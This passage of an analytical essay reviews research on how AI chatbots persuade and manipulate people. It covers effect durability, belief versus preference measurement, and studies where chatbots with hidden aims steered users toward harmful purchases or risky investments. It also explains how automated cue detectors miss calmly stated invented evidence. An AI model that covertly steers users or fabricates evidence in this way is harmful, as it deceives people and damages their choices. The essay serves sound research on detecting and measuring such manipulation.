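The two curves cross at 30 days, so the follow-up at that point cannot distinguish them. Another measurement, after a week or four months, could do so, but it would need a fairly large study. If the immediate effect is 10 points, the curves differ by 3.7 points at 120 days. With as much unexplained variation as in the disclosure study, a researcher would need about 400 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and probably more, because first ratings predict later ones less well after four months. That number counts only people who complete the follow-up, so if 45 per cent drop out, the study has to begin with about 730 per group.

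### Two weeks, two months and eighteen weeks

The best-known claim of a lasting effect comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo gave people tailored evidence against a conspiracy theory they believed, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still there two months later. A half-life of 23 days would have left only 16 per cent of the effect by then, which would have been hard to detect, so this change probably faded more slowly than the political ones. Specific counterevidence may be easier to remember than a general case for a policy.

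The paper has since needed correcting. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the public dataset contained stray rows from a code-merging error, and that the screening rules in the paper didn't match those in the analysis. The corrected data of September 2026 include 2,044 believers with complete ratings before and after the conversation, and the main results stand. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments. Only the first of the two original experiments, with 748 people, had follow-ups at ten days and two months, so the evidence that the change lasts comes from fewer people than the total.

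*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, tracked attitudes for longer. In the study, 632 Americans rated the idea of a legal market in kidneys from 1 to 9. Most then spent about four minutes with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that made utilitarian, duty-based, emotional or narrative arguments in favour. The control group wrote a paragraph about their own view. Participants answered the same question again afterwards and then after one, seven and eighteen weeks, with 350 people remaining at the end.

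Sheen concludes that the change persisted at eighteen weeks, because people who had talked to the chatbot still rated kidney markets 0.32 points higher than at the start, a statistically significant increase. But measuring persuasion requires a comparison with the control group, and that difference was no longer statistically significant at seven or eighteen weeks. The reported figures imply an effect of about 0.36 points at eighteen weeks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.9. This interval includes both zero and the immediate effect of about 0.6, so the effect could have disappeared, persisted in full, or fallen somewhere in between.

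The gap between the groups was 0.42 standard deviations straight after the conversation, then 0.26, 0.14 and 0.13. A fast drop followed by a plateau would suggest that part of the effect is permanent, but the last two estimates are too uncertain to show that there is any plateau above zero. Sheen also reports that only narrative arguments still worked at seven weeks, but this isn't evidence that their effects last longer. Their effect of 0.22 standard deviations was just large enough to be statistically significant, while the effects of utilitarian (0.19) and emotional (0.18) arguments narrowly missed significance.

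*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect that seems to grow with time. In the experiment, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, from 1 to 9. Each participant discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change the rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated the scenarios again. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. The chatbot had argued for strictness with only 26 of these people, and the average in those cases rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

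The later movements were too small to distinguish from chance, so the growth may not be real. The lasting shift is also less certain than it looks. The chatbot argued for leniency whenever the first rating was above 5 and for strictness whenever it was below, so it always pushed in the same direction as regression to the mean. If a single rating has a reliability of .70 and the overall average is 6, then even without persuasion, scenarios that began at 7.5 would average about 7.05 the next time, and those that began at 3.2 would average about 4.0. Regression would then account for over half of each shift. People probably remember their first answers a few minutes later and forget them within two weeks, so regression would also increase over time, as the effect seemed to.

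The control scenarios don't show this drift because their average combines high first ratings, which drift down, with low ones, which drift up. Teng and colleagues report that a supplementary analysis ruled out regression to the mean. Splitting the control scenarios at 5 as well would be more convincing, because it would compare scenarios with similar first ratings.

### A belief that drifts back has somewhere to return to

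Fading affects whether a rating can serve as the state $b$. Suppose two people both rate subsidies at 60. One has held that view for years, and the other stood at 50 until a chatbot moved her this morning. If 40 per cent of her change remains after a month, her expected rating then is 54, while his is still about 60. Today's rating alone is therefore not enough to predict later ratings.

A single number could still be enough if everyone drifted towards the same average at the same rate. In that case the man's 60 would fade too, and first ratings would soon stop predicting later ones. But the kidney study suggests that the differences people start with outlast those a chatbot creates. Sheen's figures for people who talked to the chatbot imply a correlation of about .7 between their first ratings and those eighteen weeks later, whereas exponential decay with a half-life of 23 days would leave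 only about 2 per cent of a difference after that time.

This comparison combines two studies on different topics, and the contrast is much weaker if 40 per cent of a chatbot's effect is permanent. A better test would use one study. Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, could check whether first ratings in their control group predict ratings a month later better than 40 per cent retention would imply. If so, a usable state needs another number for each belief, the level it tends to return to. A chatbot that moved this level would have a more lasting effect than one that moved only the current rating.

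### Whether repeated conversations add up

The shape of the decay also determines how far repeated persuasion could move someone's belief. Suppose someone has a persuasive conversation every week, and each one initially adds 10 points to her rating. If each gain decays exponentially with a half-life of 23 days, she would be 43 points above her starting position just after the eighth conversation, and the total would level off at about 52. If 40 per cent of each gain were permanent, she would be 39 points up after the eighth conversation, but her rating would keep rising by 4 points a week until it reached the end of the scale. Real totals should be much smaller because the chatbot would run out of new arguments, so these figures are mainly useful as an upper limit to compare with actual results.

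Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues followed 770 Italians through four weekly conversations with a language model (*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, 2026). Each person kept the same model and the same topic, which was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, people rated the strength of their initial arguments and said how much their opinion had changed. Their conviction mostly stayed the same. Reported opinion change varied more, and people who trusted language models tended to report more of it.

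The study's design limits how strongly this result seems to count against a build-up. Participants didn't rate their conviction before the first conversation, so their earliest rating already includes any effect of that conversation. The study also had no comparison group without AI conversations. Ratings typically moved about 10 points up or down from one week to the next, which ordinary rating error alone could produce. The platform also offered people ready-made replies that challenged the model's claims, and most chatbots don't encourage such challenges.

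*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) provides a much stronger test. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first spent eight weeks using a custom chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

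Decay can't explain most of the difference. If the covert arguments were spread evenly over the eight weeks and their effects decayed with a half-life of 23 days, about 48 per cent of the combined effect would remain at the end, but the covert effect was less than a tenth of the open one. Concealment is also an unlikely explanation, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that revealing a chatbot's purpose made it less persuasive. Demand effects may have increased the open conversation's measured effect, and at the usual 0.13 standard deviations they would account for about 40 per cent of its advantage.

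The most likely reason is that people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and mention it only in passing when they do. The same average would result if about 9 per cent of the covert group had one exchange as persuasive as the open conversation and everyone else had none. The average would then be tiny even though some people's views had changed a lot.

### The laboratory and everyday use

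Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. The open conversation in the same study had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. On a scale with a standard deviation of 27 points, as in the disclosure study, that is about 10 points, almost exactly the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found. So laboratory studies seem to measure the effect of a persuasive conversation quite well, but they overstate the effect on the average user because most users never have such a conversation.

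Hackenburg and colleagues found that long conversations full of information were the most persuasive, but they doubted that people would choose to have many of those outside a paid survey. Simon makes the same distinction between the ability to persuade and actual influence in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026).

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world. Tadepalli doesn't dispute laboratory results such as those in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), where frontier models moved people about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But Tadepalli sees no sign of the effects one would expect now that every campaign and intelligence agency can use such models. This is a fair challenge to the more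 alarming forecasts, but weaker evidence against small effects, because nobody would notice a shift of one percentage point by watching the news, even though it could decide a close referendum.

Kalla's result also depends on the subject. A chatbot with a hidden position on economic policy can argue for it only when the topic comes up. The homeowner asks about heat pumps because she has to replace her boiler, so a chatbot with a hidden aim of selling them gets her full attention for as many turns as she needs. For purchases, medical choices and other decisions people seek advice on, everyday use may resemble laboratory experiments more than Kalla's field experiment. A similar eight-week study of people who are about to make such a decision would help test this.

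### Whether manipulation has to leave a lasting change

None of the definitions in the first section requires a change to last. Kenton and colleagues' definition even covers a joke that creates a false belief until the punchline. Still, there is a case for adding this requirement. If a person has overcome an influence by the next morning, her judgement seems to be sound, and perhaps the chatbot only influenced her because of her mood at the time.

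A lasting change in belief is neither necessary for manipulation nor a sign of it. In the case of the invented discount, the homeowner signs the contract for a heat pump at nine in the evening because she believes the price will go up at midnight. At breakfast she finds the same price on the website. Her false belief lasted twelve hours and none of it remains after a month, but she has bought a heat pump that she regrets. An engineer who explains how a heat pump draws warmth from freezing air may change what she believes for the rest of her life, and nobody would call that manipulation.

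If the change fades, her belief has not necessarily become more accurate. She can forget a real trial result as easily as an invented one, and when she forgets the real one, her belief moves away from what the evidence supports.

Requiring that a change last might even pick out the wrong cases. Sheen's study draws on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo that attitudes last when people have thought hard about the arguments and fade when they have responded to superficial cues, such as an attractive speaker. If that is right, the effects of honest argument will often outlast those of a trick, and a definition that counted only lasting changes would miss many of the tricks. The kidney study doesn't confirm the theory, since the effects of emotional arguments did not fade detectably faster than those of the other arguments.

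People may also keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it. In a second experiment, Sheen asked people a week later what they remembered of a conversation with GPT-4o. Those with vivid memories of it showed more positive attitude change, but how accurately they recalled the argument made no difference. Someone who has forgotten that her view came from a cold-weather trial won't think to revise it when she reads that the trial never took place. An explicit correction can still work. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), it reversed beliefs that a chatbot had induced.

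Duration does matter for how much harm an influence can do, because the belief has to last until the person acts on it. With a half-life of 23 days, a 10-point effect shrinks to 1.6 points by an election 60 days away, but is still 9.7 points if the conversation happens the day before. A persuader who knows how quickly the effect decays can time the conversation accordingly. Researchers studying a particular decision therefore need a rating from the moment people make it. For the homeowner, that is nine in the evening, when she has the contract in front of her.

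## From reported beliefs to preferences and actions

Whether the homeowner signs that contract depends on what she believes about heat pumps and on what she wants. A belief rating measures only her beliefs, which is a problem for definitions of manipulation that also refer to preferences, such as the one from El-Sayed and colleagues.

The word "preference" also has two meanings. Manski (2004) points out in *Measuring Expectations* that economists who study uncertain choices usually mean a ranking of outcomes, while decision theorists often mean a ranking of actions. When the trial results convince the homeowner that heat pumps cope with frost, she may start to rank buying one above buying a boiler. Her ranking of actions has changed, but she wants a warm house and a low bill as much as before. If this counted as a change in preference, almost all useful advice would change preferences, so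 it makes more sense to reserve "change in preference" for a change in how she ranks outcomes or in how much of one she would give up for another.

### One investment, two explanations

Suppose she puts off the purchase and asks a chatbot how to divide her £10,000 of savings between a share fund and a savings account. A standard rule from finance gives the share of her savings to put into the fund:

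$$\text{risky share} = \frac{\text{expected return} - \text{safe return}}{\text{risk aversion} \times \text{variance}}.$$

The expected return and the variance are beliefs about how much the fund will earn on average and how widely its returns will vary. Risk aversion is a preference, which measures how much extra return she wants for taking risk. The savings account pays 2 per cent, and she puts the variance at 0.04. If she expects the fund to earn 6 per cent and her risk aversion is 2.5, she should put 40 per cent of her savings into the fund.

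After the conversation she puts in 60 per cent. Two different changes would explain this:

$$\frac{0.08-0.02}{2.5\times 0.04}=60\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.06-0.02}{1.67\times 0.04}\approx 60\%.$$

The allocation alone cannot show what the chatbot changed. It may have convinced her that the fund will earn 8 per cent, convinced her that the fund is less volatile, with a variance of 0.027, or lowered her risk aversion from 2.5 to about 1.7. It may also have changed all three by smaller amounts.

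A researcher could ask her what return and variance she expects. If neither has changed, the rule implies that her risk aversion has fallen. The researcher could check this by offering her a coin toss in which she wins £1,300 or loses £1,000. Her opinion of the fund doesn't affect this choice, because she knows the odds of a coin toss. If the £10,000 is all she has, then under the usual assumptions behind the rule, she should refuse the toss if her risk aversion is 2.5 and accept it if it is 1.7.

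Manski makes the same point with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as a sign that people care about fairness. Manski works out the best offer for six types of proposer, each combining one of two preferences (caring only about their own money, or equally about both players' money) with one of three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, including two that care only about their own money.

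This is also a problem for recommender systems that infer preferences from clicks. A user may choose more cooking videos because she has come to like cooking, or because she now expects the videos to be good. Manski proposes asking people for probabilities and analysing these together with their choices.

### How far actions follow beliefs

Even an accurate measure of belief may say little about what someone will do. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) includes a simple model of a yes-or-no choice. Apply it to the heat pump, and say that the homeowner loses 1 unit of value if she buys one that fails in frost and gains $U$ units if it copes. With a credence of $q$ that it will cope, she should buy if

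$$-(1-q)+qU>0, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q>\frac{1}{1+U}.$$

If $U$ is 1, she buys a heat pump when her credence is above 50 per cent. Her neighbour, who hates his gas bills, has a $U$ of 3 and buys above 25 per cent. If a trial result moves both of them from 20 to 43 per cent, he buys one and she doesn't. If the chatbot then makes her care more about cutting her own gas use, so that her $U$ rises to 1.5, her threshold falls to 40 per cent and she buys, although her credence is still 43 per cent.

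Real investors act on their beliefs much less than the portfolio rule implies. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, surveyed clients of the investment company Vanguard every two months and matched 32,198 responses to the clients' actual accounts. Investors who expected shares to return 1 percentage point more over the next year held only 0.8 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares, compared with the 10 points the rule implies for the homeowner. Error in the survey answers does not explain most of this gap. Investors who paid attention, traded often, felt confident in their beliefs and held their money in tax-advantaged accounts responded about five times as strongly as the average.

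Changes in these investors' expectations hardly predicted whether they would trade. Among those who did trade, the changes helped predict whether they bought or sold shares, and how much. This suggests that a belief can have little visible effect until something else makes the person reconsider what to do. The homeowner may view heat pumps more favorably for years but do nothing until her boiler breaks.

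The gap remains when researchers also measure preferences. *Heterogeneity in Expectations, Risk Tolerance, and Household Stock Shares* (Ameriks, Kézdi and colleagues, 2018) estimated each person's risk tolerance and the returns and variance they expected. All three were related to how much people held in shares. The relative strengths of these relationships were roughly what theory predicts, but the relationships themselves were only about 5 per cent as strong as predicted. Both studies compare beliefs that people already held or formed for themselves, so a belief that a chatbot has just changed might affect behaviour more or less than these did.

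### Signing a real petition

*Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars and environmental behaviour, warns in its review of earlier research that effects on beliefs, intentions and behaviour are not interchangeable. The largest test of this with chatbots is *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, some of whom took part in both.

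Each participant was randomly assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. They rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. Most then talked with an AI model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling, with a model. Conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. Everyone then repeated both ratings and could sign the petition. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and submitted the form.

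In the first experiment, with 8,000 responses, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. They also led people to give the organisation an extra 8p on average from a bonus of between 50p and £4. People could raise more money for it by clicking up to 100 times, and they made 2.3 more clicks after a persuasive conversation, although this effect depended partly on a single petition about child poverty. In the second experiment, with 9,950 responses, signing rose by 19.7 points, but support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

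Hackenburg and colleagues then checked whether the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of instructions to make 15 versions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18.

With so few versions, these correlations are very imprecise. A standard approximation gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a moderate correlation is still possible. Chance differences between the groups would also make any real correlation look weaker.

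The results for factual arguments are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the model to supply information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other instructions. Yet the effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the factual strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7. How much people said they had learned closely tracked the effects on attitudes but not those on signing.

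These results undermine the common practice of ranking chatbots or persuasion techniques by their effect on attitudes and assuming that the ranking also holds for behaviour. They do not show that attitudes and actions are unrelated within a person, because the comparisons are between versions of the chatbot. Someone whose support rose may still have been more likely to sign than someone whose support stayed the same.

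One reason for the mismatch is that the two effects occurred mostly in different people. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues report that this pattern did not arise simply because supporters were already near the top of the scale. Many supporters had probably never heard of the petition, so a chatbot could get them to sign by drawing their attention to it and asking, without changing what they thought or wanted.

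It is hard to tell how much of the effect came from attention to the petition rather than persuasion, because the control group talked about an unrelated subject. Adding a group that discussed the petition with a neutral chatbot would help separate the two. The study measured attitudes, but a relevant belief could have changed without affecting them. For example, a person whose support for a ban on facial recognition stays at 6 out of 7 may sign because the chatbot has convinced her that petitions work.

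### Donating real money

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by several of the same researchers, measured attitudes to British policies on a scale from 0 to 100 in three of its four experiments. The AI models moved people 8.2 points further than randomly recruited members of the public did, 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The AI still led by 4.1 points when 43 of the debaters returned after coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written. The lead disappeared only when the researchers restricted the AI to the length and speed of human messages, which cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

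The fourth experiment measured donations. Its 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus after their conversation and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some had talked with Claude Opus 4.6, and others with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. A control group had talked with an AI about something non-political. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p. The AI persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, and the people it persuaded gave more.

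In a separate experiment on attitudes, canvassers from the same firm had about half as much effect as the AI. The AI was therefore more persuasive than the canvassers on both attitudes and donations, although the petition study found no such match between attitudes and actions across techniques. This is only one comparison, and the AI had different instructions in the two experiments. For donations, the researchers told it to explain what a gift would achieve.

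That strategy seems aimed at beliefs, but the donations do not show whether it worked by changing them. People may have given more because they came to believe 50p would do more good than they had thought, because they came to care more about the children, or because they felt awkward about refusing. After the conversation, participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, from emotional appeals to factual information. These uniformly higher ratings may simply reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

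About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and faced the same choice. The researchers could no longer detect any effect of the first conversation, with either the AI or a canvasser, though the charity kept the original donations. The AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. An effect with a half-life of 23 days would be close to zero by then, so a small part of the change seems to fade much more slowly, if at all.

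### Rating the options instead of the belief

Researchers can get closer to preferences by asking people to rate options. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. About half considered three purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the others considered three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario described a hypothetical user's situation and offered four options, one that the researchers had designed to be the best for that user and three that were harmful in some way. For the purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably did not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but expensive subscription fees.

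Participants rated every option from 1 to 10, discussed the choice with a GPT-4o chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. One version of the chatbot was neutral and tried to help. A second had a hidden aim of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how the average ratings changed.

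| Chatbot | Purchases: best option | Purchases: hidden target | Emotional problems: best option | Emotional problems: hidden target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +1.00 | +0.21 | +1.03 | −0.29 |
| Hidden aim | −0.60 | +1.50 | −0.17 | +1.44 |
| Hidden aim and tactics | −1.34 | +1.66 | −0.28 | +0.62 |

Sabour and colleagues treat the highest-rated option as the person's choice. For purchases, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases after talking to the chatbot that had a hidden aim, compared with 28.3 per cent after talking to the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 per cent, but its detailed results support the lower figures.) For emotional problems, the shares were 42.3 and 12.8 per cent. These shares include people who switched from one harmful option to another.

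For purchases, adding the list of tactics seemed to move the ratings further, but it did not lead more people to switch. This could be chance, or most people who were going to switch may have already done so without the list. Once someone rates the harmful option above the best one, widening the gap does not change their choice.

Nobody in this study bought anything or lost money, so a rating of 8 for a fitness tracker may not mean that the person would pay for it. Participants also judged the options for a user whose needs and budget the researchers had set. This makes mistaken choices easier to identify, but it's harder to tell whether the chatbot changed what participants wanted for themselves.

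The kind of harmful option a person comes to favour is some evidence of what changed. Someone who comes to favour the product that probably doesn't exist most likely has a false belief about it, while someone who knowingly favours the tracker that is over budget may have come to value extra features more. The published averages don't separate these cases. If Sabour and colleagues had also asked how likely each product was to exist and what it would cost over two years, they could have checked whether the false beliefs were enough to explain the new ratings.

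### When a belief rating is a good guide to action

A belief rating should predict action fairly well when the person has to make a decision anyway, the belief bears directly on which option is better, and a small change in the belief would change her choice. These conditions hold for the homeowner with a broken boiler and a credence of 43 per cent, but not for an investor with no plans to trade or someone asked about subsidies she has no part in deciding.

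A person's actions can also change while her belief rating stays the same. The chatbot may remind her of something she already meant to do, make it easier to do, or put enough social pressure on her that she gives in. Studies that record only beliefs will therefore miss the pressure cases in Kenton and colleagues' definition. Changed behaviour does not establish manipulation either, because a polite reminder also changes behaviour.

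### Measures that would identify a change in preference

Economists have looked for signs that persuasion works through something other than belief. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009) describes two. The first is that a message changes behaviour even though it contains no relevant information. In a South African experiment, adding a photograph of an attractive woman to a loan offer increased take-up about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by 2 percentage points. The second is that people make an effort to avoid the message, which they would have little reason to do if they expected only useful information. When fundraisers announced their visit a day in advance, 10 to 25 per cent fewer households were at home.

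Neither sign is conclusive. DellaVigna and Gentzkow note that an uninformative feature may still affect people's beliefs, either because they take it as a signal of quality or because it directs their attention to certain facts. Avoidance suggests that people dislike being asked, which is different from a change in what they value.

It would be better to measure the threshold in the purchase model directly. Before and after the conversation, a researcher could ask the homeowner whether she would buy the heat pump if an independent engineer put its chance of coping with frost at 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on. The lowest chance at which she says yes is her threshold. The researcher would also ask for her own credence and record whether she actually buys the pump. The table gives four possible results.

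| Her credence | Her threshold | What she does | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 20 to 43% | Stays at 50% | Does not buy | Her belief changed, but not enough |
| Rises from 43 to 60% | Stays at 50% | Buys | Her belief changed |
| Stays at 43% | Falls from 50 to 40% | Buys | Her preference changed |
| Stays at 60% | Stays at 50% | Buys when the chatbot suggests it | The chatbot prompted her to act |

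To separate prompting from persuasion, the experiment would need one group that talks to a neutral chatbot about the same purchase and another that talks to no chatbot. It would also benefit from real stakes, such as an actual discount on a heat pump for some participants or, in the investment example, a real payout from the coin toss.

A lower threshold could still come from a change in a belief that the researcher didn't ask about. If the chatbot has told a participant that heat pumps are cheap to run, she will accept a greater risk that hers fails in frost, even though her preferences haven't changed. The researcher therefore has to state the running costs, the noise and anything else that matters to her in every question, or ask for her beliefs about them too. Otherwise, a change in those beliefs will look like a change in preference.

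## Whether belief change separates manipulation from honest persuasion

A chatbot that invents a cold-weather trial can raise the homeowner's credence from 20 to 43 per cent, the same increase a real trial would produce. So we can't always identify manipulation from a change in belief. Belief change could still be useful evidence if manipulation usually moved people further than honest argument does, just as fever is useful evidence of infection even though it has other causes. Three large studies help test this.

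### Three times as many cues, almost the same results

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which covers nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever a system tries to undermine someone's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

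Each participant considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements, and gave a position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then learned more in one of three ways:

- Under explicit steering, the language model Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side with a hidden aim and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Under non-explicit steering, it had the same kind of hidden aim but no instruction to use those tactics, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
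- In the control group, people turned over information cards that also favoured one side.

Afterwards they stated their position again and had two chances to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

The researchers turned the positions into two yes-or-no measures. People who started on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards had a "flipped belief" if they crossed 50. Everyone else had a "strengthened belief" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

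These thresholds don't reflect the size of a change. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but a move from 10 to 49, which is almost 20 times as large, does not. Similarly, a move from 96 to 98 counts as strengthening, but one from 60 to 79 does not. The measures also cover more than belief. In the policy question, people report their support, which is an attitude. In the other two, they divide money between funds or say which supplement they prefer.

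Another language model then checked every chatbot response in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. The table compares how often the model found these cues with what participants did. The percentages for participants come from the published counts.

| Public policy | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
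| Responses with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Flipped belief | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Gave up some of a bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The explicitly steered chatbot used cues in more than three times as many responses as the other chatbot, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between them. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations between language models, where adding an instruction to manipulate did not consistently increase persuasion.

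The extra cues may still have had some effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in flips runs from about −2 to 10 percentage points. At the upper end, they would account for about half the gap between explicit steering and the cards.

In finance and health, the explicitly steered chatbot did significantly better on three of the eight outcomes, strengthening more beliefs in both domains and flipping more in health. The researchers didn't count cues in these domains because they had validated the automated judge only on policy conversations. The difference in cues is therefore known only for policy, where the outcomes did not differ. The three differences in finance and health could come from cues or from false claims, which only one of the chatbots had instructions to avoid.

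Outcomes also differed significantly between people in India and people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, which combined both chatbots and the cards. If the size of a change measured manipulation, the same chatbot with the same instructions would be more manipulative in one country than in another. It may well be more dangerous there without being more manipulative.

### What a list of cues can miss

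The researchers also looked at individual cues. In the corrected version of their results, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less movement towards the chatbot's side. Hostile descriptions of other groups and attempts to make people doubt the information around them were associated with more movement.

Appeals to guilt may still work. A chatbot may turn to them only after its other arguments have failed, in which case the people who receive them were already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they examined. An experiment that randomly assigned which cue the chatbot used would give a much clearer answer.

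The cue counts contain errors. The automated judge was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but only 57 per cent on a deliberately difficult set. These errors make any real link between cues and outcomes look weaker than it is.

A bigger problem is that none of the eight cues covers a false statement made calmly. "A trial in Norway found that 94 per cent of heat pumps coped at minus 20" contains no guilt, fear or urgency, even if the trial never happened. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, finds that language models persuade mainly through logic and evidence, while humans rely more on emotion and social pressure. A list of mostly pressure tactics could therefore miss much of what a dishonest chatbot does. The policy experiments show that these eight cues are a poor guide to belief change, but not whether a better measure of the process would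 work.

### Hidden aims in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* compares individual conversations rather than groups. Its dataset, PUPPET, contains 1,035 conversations in which people in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Two of the six versions were neutral. In the other four, the chatbot had a hidden aim and could choose from a changing list of tactics, such as flattery or appeals to authority. Two of these had a harmful aim, such as pushing the person towards risky investments, and two had a beneficial one. People rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

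The researchers then scored every transcript with methods from four earlier projects on manipulation and persuasion. They compared the nine resulting scores with the absolute size of each person's change in belief. Eight of the nine correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. The ninth, for a general rating of persuasiveness, was 0.137, which means that rating accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation.

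Giving the chatbot a harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief. But the manipulation scores were almost unrelated to how far each person moved.

### How strong a link noise could hide

Absolute change counts random error in the ratings as movement, so some of the weakness must come from noise. A standard correction, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, estimates how strong a correlation would be without it:

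$$\text{corrected correlation} = \frac{\text{observed correlation}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of the score} \times \text{reliability of the outcome}}}.$$

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) use this correction to compare automated tests of persuasion. They judge the result against 0.7, a common benchmark for two measures of the same thing.

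Rough figures are enough to apply it to PUPPET. People's belief changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. If each rating contains an error of 10 points and the changes are roughly bell-shaped, absolute change has a reliability of only about 0.3. The manipulation scores are noisy too. In a small validation sample, a language model's ratings correlated at 0.57 with human ratings, and squaring this also gives a reliability of about 0.3.

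With these figures, a true correlation of 0.7 would shrink to about 0.21. That is more than four times the largest of the eight correlations near zero, and with 1,035 people, chance would rarely move a correlation by more than 0.06. A true correlation of 0.3 would shrink to 0.09, which chance could just about reduce to near zero. So noise may be hiding a modest link between manipulative language and belief change, but not one strong enough to use either as a measure of the other.

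The researchers also asked four language models to predict each person's second rating from the transcript and the first rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, which the researchers take as evidence that the conversation contains information about belief change.

It may carry less than that suggests, because the first rating alone predicts change, through regression to the mean. If the first and second ratings are equally spread out, the correlation between the first rating and the change is

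$$-\frac{\text{standard deviation of the changes}}{2 \times \text{standard deviation of the ratings}} = -\frac{22}{2 \times 25} = -0.44.$$

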